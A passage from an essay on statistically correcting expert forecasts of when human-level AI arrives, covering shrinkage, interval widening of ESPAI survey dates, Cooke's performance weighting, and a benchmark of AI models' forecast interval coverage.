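where a negative number is an improvement. The correction therefore helps whenever r turns out to be above about 1.65. If the experts were well calibrated all along, it makes the score worse by 0.22, and if the ratio really is 3, it improves the score by 0.45.

### When few questions have resolved

With little data, the analyst should apply only part of the estimated correction, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose that biases in similar surveys average zero and have variance B, and that a single error varies around the bias with variance v. After n independent outcomes, the best estimate of the bias is the average error multiplied by

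n/(n + v/B).

If errors typically vary by 1 point and biases by half a point, v/B is 4. The justified correction is then a fifth of the apparent bias after one outcome, half after four, and about nine-tenths after forty. Ten benchmark questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much information as 1.6 independent outcomes, so they justify correcting a little over a quarter of the apparent bias. The benchmark record is therefore a reason to move AI forecasts toward faster progress, but by less than the full size of the past misses.

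Variance ratios need even more caution. With normal errors, a ratio estimated from n independent outcomes has a standard error of √(2/n) times the true ratio, or 63% of it when n is 5. The analyst can treat a ratio from similar surveys as if it came from a chosen number of extra outcomes. If LEAP's first five independent outcomes gave a ratio of 5, and she gave a ratio of 2 from similar surveys the weight of ten outcomes, her estimate would be (5 × 5 + 10 × 2)/15, or 3. She would then widen the intervals by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.2. The weight of ten reflects her judgement of how closely the other surveys resemble LEAP, and she should reduce their influence as results come in.

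### What a borrowed factor does to ESPAI's dates

No survey has a record of errors for forecasts decades ahead, so an analyst who wants to correct AI timelines has to borrow a factor from elsewhere. The 2023 ESPAI respondents who named years for HLMI gave median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% dates. A variance ratio of 3, about what Clements's data imply for growth two years ahead, means widening by √3, or 1.73. On a logarithmic scale, the new early date is

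20 × (5/20)^1.73 ≈ 1.8 years,

and the new late date is 20 × (50/20)^1.73, or about 98 years.

The survey took place in October 2023, so this adjustment gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving before about August 2025, compared with the roughly 1% implied by the original answers. HLMI didn't arrive, but that is weak evidence against the adjustment, since events with a 10% chance usually don't happen. The larger problem with the adjustment is that researchers in 2023 knew much more about the next 22 months than about the 2070s, because they could see what existing systems were unable to do. This gave them good reason to think HLMI was more than 22 months away.

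The two ends of an interval for a date are forecasts at different horizons, and economists are more overprecise at longer horizons. Widening both ends by the same factor doesn't account for this. An analyst could instead keep the early date and widen only the late side, which would give 5, 20 and 98 years, though nobody has tested that rule either.

The table also shows the effect of moving every date 30% closer. The 30% figure is invented, but the direction of the shift matches the benchmark record. The probabilities assume a normal curve on a logarithmic scale on each side of the median.

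| Adjustment | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance by end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years | 17% | 97% |
| Widening | 1.8 years | 20 years | 98 years | 29% | 86% |
| Shift | 3.5 years | 14 years | 35 years | 27% | 99% |
| Both | 1.3 years | 14 years | 68 years | 36% | 92% |

Both corrections make early arrival more likely, and together they more than double the chance of arrival by 2030. The shift moves the 90% date earlier, while the widening moves it later. For someone who gave weight to the FAOL answers, the shift would be toward later dates. Both corrections would then move the 90% date later, but they would have opposite effects on the chance of early arrival.

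Widening a distribution without moving its median still affects the median later, once some of the dates it covers have passed and can be ruled out. By December 2026, about 16% of the widened distribution and 4% of the original lay on dates that had already passed. Ruling out those dates moves the median to 2049 for the widened distribution, but only to 2044 for the original.

Widening each respondent's distribution can also correct for overconfidence twice. If individual respondents had a variance ratio of 3, ESPAI's linear pool for HLMI would already be about the right width, because it includes their disagreement. Tripling everyone's variance before pooling would make the pool's variance more than twice what it should be. An analyst should therefore pool the distributions first and then estimate how much correction the pool still needs.

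### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Roger Cooke's classical model corrects the panel by giving some experts more weight than others. Experts state their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the quantities of interest and for perhaps ten test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the 95th.

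The analyst calculates how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to match those shares as badly as this one did. This probability is the expert's calibration score. The analyst multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions, and uses the product as the expert's weight in a linear pool. Experts with calibration scores below a chosen threshold receive no weight.

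The calibration score falls very quickly as an expert's answers depart from her stated probabilities. Suppose one expert has one answer out of ten below her 90% interval, four in each middle range and one above. Her score is about 0.83. A colleague with three answers below his interval, two in each middle range and three above scores about 0.002. Even if his information score is twice hers, she gets more than 99% of their combined weight.

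With only ten questions, some of that difference could be luck. An expert whose 90% intervals really contain 60% of answers would still capture eight or more of the ten answers about one time in six. In a panel the size of ESPAI's, hundreds of overconfident researchers could pass by luck.

The method does fairly well in out-of-sample tests. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, repeatedly set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and checked them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies on the product of calibration and information. Their advantage came from more informative distributions, and their calibration was worse than that of equal weights. Losing calibration to gain information is a bad choice for AI timelines, where the main concern is that intervals are already too narrow.

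An early attempt to check AI experts' calibration shows how hard it is to find good test questions. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. They included four questions about events that could happen within three years, such as the arrival of fully self-driving cars by the end of 2021. Some outcomes were still unknown when they analysed the survey, so they flagged the 41 of 157 experts who had given a probability of 0% or 100%.

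The flag had no significant relationship with the experts' median dates. It was significantly related to the width of their ranges for the automation of 99% of human tasks, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't state how they coded the flag, so it is unclear which group gave the wider ranges. They called the results "ultimately inconclusive" and did not weight forecasts by performance. The flag was also a crude measure of skill. Fully self-driving cars weren't available by the end of 2021, so an expert who answered 0% gave the best possible forecast.

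Even with better questions, short-run accuracy may not identify good long-run forecasters. In the XPT, it was almost uncorrelated with people's views on risks by 2100, and nobody yet knows which of those views are right. Short-run questions can reveal which experts ignore base rates or give intervals that are far too narrow, and those habits probably affect their long-range forecasts. But short-run questions can't test beliefs about what happens later. An expert who expects AI progress to stall in 2032 might give the same forecasts for 2027 as one who expects it to continue. Weighting experts modestly by short-run accuracy, or removing only the worst-calibrated ones, would make some use of their record without relying on it to settle that disagreement.

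### AI forecasting systems as a check

AI models can answer thousands of questions that resolve within months, so analysts can measure the width of their intervals far more precisely than any expert panel's. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions about news events, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models could search about 320,000 articles from the first eight months of 2025.

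None of the models reached 90% coverage. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, 61.5%. If the errors were normally distributed and unbiased, Gemini's intervals would have needed to be about 1.3 times as wide to reach 90%, and DeepSeek's 1.9 times.

Some of the patterns resemble those in people. The models gave wider intervals when their estimates were further from the truth, but not wide enough. Coverage was usually above 80% for quantities between 1 and 10 and below 65% for those over 100,000. Asking for a 90% interval, instead of leaving the level unstated, raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 68% to 75% and reduced the size of its misses enough to improve its interval score as well. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but did little for GPT-5.1.

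Newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company, so models released since then may do better still. An analyst can also correct a model's intervals more easily than a panel's. She could estimate the model's widening factor from several hundred resolved questions, separately for each type of quantity, and test it on several hundred later ones.

A corrected model would be most useful for questions due within a year. If its 80% interval for next December's best benchmark score were twice as wide as the panel's, the organisers could ask the experts what they knew that justified the narrower range. The model's answer shouldn't count as an independent vote, because it was trained on much of the same published material the experts have read, including their own forecasts. Good coverage over five months is also no evidence of good coverage for dates in the 2040s,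 because neither models nor people have any resolved forecasts for those years.
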